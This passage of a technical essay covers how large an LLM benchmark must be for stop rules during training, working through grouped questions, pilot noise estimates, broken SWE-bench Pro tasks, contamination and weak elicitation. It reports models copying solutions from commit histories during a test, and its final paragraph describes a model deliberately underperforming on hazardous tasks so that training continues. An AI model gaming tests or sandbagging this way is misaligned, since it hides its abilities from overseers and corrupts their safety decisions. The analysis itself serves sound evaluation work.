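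Other methods choose which questions to ask. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided a budget of 1,100 outputs between programming tasks and repeated runs. Its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%, about what doubling the number of questions would achieve. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) used earlier models' results to pick the most informative questions, and matched the precision of uniform sampling with as little as a fifth of the queries. It estimates accuracy on a fixed bank of questions, however, so the savings apply when a benchmark is read narrowly, as a measure of performance on those questions alone.

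Once the model has answered every question in the bank, the developer can still reduce error by varying the prompt wording. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) divided a budget on MMLU among questions, prompt wordings and repeated answers. The usual approach, covering as many questions as possible, stopped reducing error when the questions ran out. Moving the surplus to other wordings roughly halved the error at large budgets. A stop rule can also use several wordings, as long as the developer fixes them in advance and uses the same mixture at every look.

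### Questions from few sources

All these sizes count independent questions. If questions come in groups of m with correlation ρ, then n of them carry the information of

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each passage has ten questions and the correlation between them is 0.2, detecting a fall to 74% takes about 2,200 questions from 220 passages, instead of 790 independent questions. Adding questions about the same passages soon stops helping. As the number of questions per passage (m) grows, the effective number of questions approaches the number of passages divided by the correlation (ρ), so 20 passages can never give more precision than 100 independent questions.

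In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested whether developers can predict this loss. GSM-Symbolic is a mathematics benchmark that makes many variants of each problem by changing details, such as the numbers, in a template. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for ten variants from each of ten templates. The effect was much weaker among the software tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where 40 tasks from two projects gave about as precise a score as 26 drawn at random.

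The predictions were accurate when they included the actual sampling plan. On SWE-bench, results from ten earlier systems predicted the loss of precision for a typical new one to within 3% in most designs, and results from three were nearly as accurate. On GSM-Symbolic, the textbook formula alone was off by 13% to 21% because it doesn't account for drawing 100 templates using up much of a limited pool. A developer can often plan from published results, but should simulate the draw it will actually make.

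### Estimating the noise from a pilot

The formulas need figures for question noise and answer noise, which a developer can get by running a similar model on some of the questions at least twice. Let s be the share of the r answers to one question that are right. Then

answer noise = average of [r/(r − 1)] × s(1 − s)

question noise = variance of s across questions − answer noise/r

Suppose a pilot asks 200 questions twice, and the model gets 144 right both times, 24 wrong both times and 32 right once. The average score is 80%. Only the 32 split questions contribute to the answer noise. Each contributes 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, so the average over all 200 questions is 0.08. The variance of s, a question's average score over its two answers, is 0.12. Subtracting half the answer noise leaves 0.08 for the variance between questions. Both values of 0.08 match the Beta distribution at 80%.

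Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs for the pilot. In their data, a pilot of that size on half the problems predicted how much repetition would help on the other half almost as well as all five runs did. For grouped questions, Miller advises drawing whole groups, since the correlation between questions about the same passage can't be estimated from one question per passage. Pilots often have too few groups to estimate that correlation well. Qiu's estimate from 15 original problems ranged from 0.66 to 0.85, depending on which problems were in the pilot, and it became almost useless when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded.

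The pilot model should have about the accuracy at which the rule will operate and should answer at the same temperature. Late checkpoints from an earlier run of similar size are the best source, because they can also be used to measure checkpoint noise. The calculation has to include that noise separately, because it doesn't shrink as the benchmark grows. If it has a standard deviation of one point, the benchmark needed to detect a fall to 74% over 20 looks grows from 790 questions to about 1,460. For a fall to 77%, no number of questions is enough, because the two margins add up to 2.80 + 1.28 = 4.08 standard deviations, or 4.1 points from checkpoint noise alone, and the gap is only three points. The developer would have to average several checkpoints or accept lower power at each look.

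### What one training guide settled on

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's guide, describes a benchmark that was too small for choosing between checkpoints. Verma was training a small model to answer questions by searching, and chose between checkpoints using about 36 questions from each dataset. At an accuracy of 50%, the 95% interval for 36 questions extends 16.3 percentage points either way. One checkpoint scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and 41.7% on another dataset. On 500 questions from each, it scored 55.6% and 35.0%, and the ranking of neighbouring checkpoints also changed.

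Verma then set a minimum of 500 questions per dataset for choosing a checkpoint, which gives a margin of error of 4.4 points either way. He still uses 36-question checks, but only as a rough sign that something is happening. A stopping rule that checks accuracy 20 times requires more of a benchmark than a single choice between checkpoints does. With 500 questions and a healthy accuracy of 80%, such a rule would have 90% power to detect a fall to about 72%, but would usually miss a fall to 77%.

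Even with the larger sample of 500 questions per dataset, two of Verma's evaluations gave average scores of 30.8% and 23.1% for the same checkpoint. Sampling error is unlikely to explain so large a gap. He lists differences in the question file, the tool description and answer extraction among the possible causes, but doesn't identify which was responsible.

### When no more questions exist

Sometimes a benchmark can't be enlarged, because experts have written all the questions they can or because the abilities it tests are so specialised that few good tasks exist. A developer with a fixed set of 200 questions can instead solve the formula for p1, the true accuracy that the rule will detect with 90% power.

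| Rule on 200 questions | Highest accuracy caught with 90% power |
|---|---|
| 20 looks, one answer each, F = 5% | 68% |
| 5 looks instead of 20 | 69% |
| F = 20% instead of 5% | 69% |
| Ten answers per question | 71% |
| All three changes | 73% |

The simplest option is to widen the margin. The developer keeps the first rule but states that it protects against a fall to 68% rather than 74%. This is acceptable if a smaller loss would do little harm, or if repeated checks will catch a lasting decline soon enough.

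Averaging answers gains the most here, though question noise limits the gain. Checking the benchmark less often gains only a point and lengthens the delay before a stop. Accepting a higher false-alarm rate gains about as much, and may be reasonable when a stop means only a day's pause. In that case, the written rule should include a warning that about one healthy run in five will trigger it. Even with all three changes, 200 questions are not quite enough to detect a fall to 74% reliably.

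According to Wang, a very small agent benchmark can be unreliable even if nobody can solve its tasks by guessing. He accepts that one solution to an important open problem would be convincing on its own. But when success is that unlikely, a failure provides almost no information, and once models solve some tasks and fail others, the usual sampling error returns. He suggests getting more information from each task than a pass or a fail, as human interviewers do when they look at how a candidate reached an answer. For a stop rule on 15 hard tasks, engineers could score intermediate steps, provided they define those steps before the run.

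### Errors that more questions leave untouched

The formulas describe how far a score differs from the model's average on questions of the same kind, graded the same way. A larger benchmark estimates that average more precisely but does not correct any error in it.

A benchmark can contain many faulty questions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reported an audit of SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that the company had earlier recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. OpenAI's researchers, working with AI agents that could run the code, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A panel of experienced engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdrew its recommendation.

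Many tests required details that were missing from the instructions, which lowered scores by rejecting correct work. Others checked too little, which raised scores by letting incomplete work pass. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some of the broken ones.

Suppose a tenth of the questions in the running example are broken, so that every answer to them is marked wrong. A model that gets 80% of the sound questions right would average 72%. The 77% rule would stop it at 93% of looks with 200 questions, and at practically every look with 1,000. A drop rule is less affected, because the broken questions lower the baseline too. They still reduce its power, since a question that every model fails can't show a decline.

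Leaked answers raise scores. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called that benchmark "increasingly contaminated", meaning that its material had appeared in models' training data. Models can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that the ranking service Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro after some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the public record of past changes.

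Leaked benchmark answers can disable a floor rule. If a model has memorised a fifth of the answers, and its accuracy on the other questions falls from 80% to 74%, its overall accuracy falls only from 84% to 79.2%. The 790-question rule with a threshold of 76% would then have about a 1% chance of firing, instead of 90% without the leak. Under a ceiling rule, the same leak would cause false stops.

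Weak elicitation means testing a model in a way that fails to bring out what it can do. In one of Verma's evaluations, a limit of 512 tokens (short pieces of text) cut the model off before it reached its answer, and the grading script marked the unfinished work wrong, so the model seemed broken. With a limit of 2,048 tokens and stricter extraction of answers, it scored 90.5%. In another case, training appeared to improve a model by 16.7 points, but when Verma let both versions reason at length before answering, the trained version scored 23.6 points lower than the untrained one.

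Weak elicitation hides a dangerous ability under a ceiling rule, and can look like a decline under a floor rule. If training leads a model to write longer reasoning, more of its answers will hit the length limit, and the score will fall even though the ability is intact. Engineers can catch this by recording the share of unfinished answers each time they run the benchmark.

A model that deliberately underperforms is harder to detect because its answers look like ordinary failures. Suppose a model could pass 70% of a set of hazardous tasks but deliberately passes only 40%, and the developer continues training only if the score is significantly below 50% at the 5% level. The developer would continue about a third of the time with 45 tasks and more than 99% of the time with 450.
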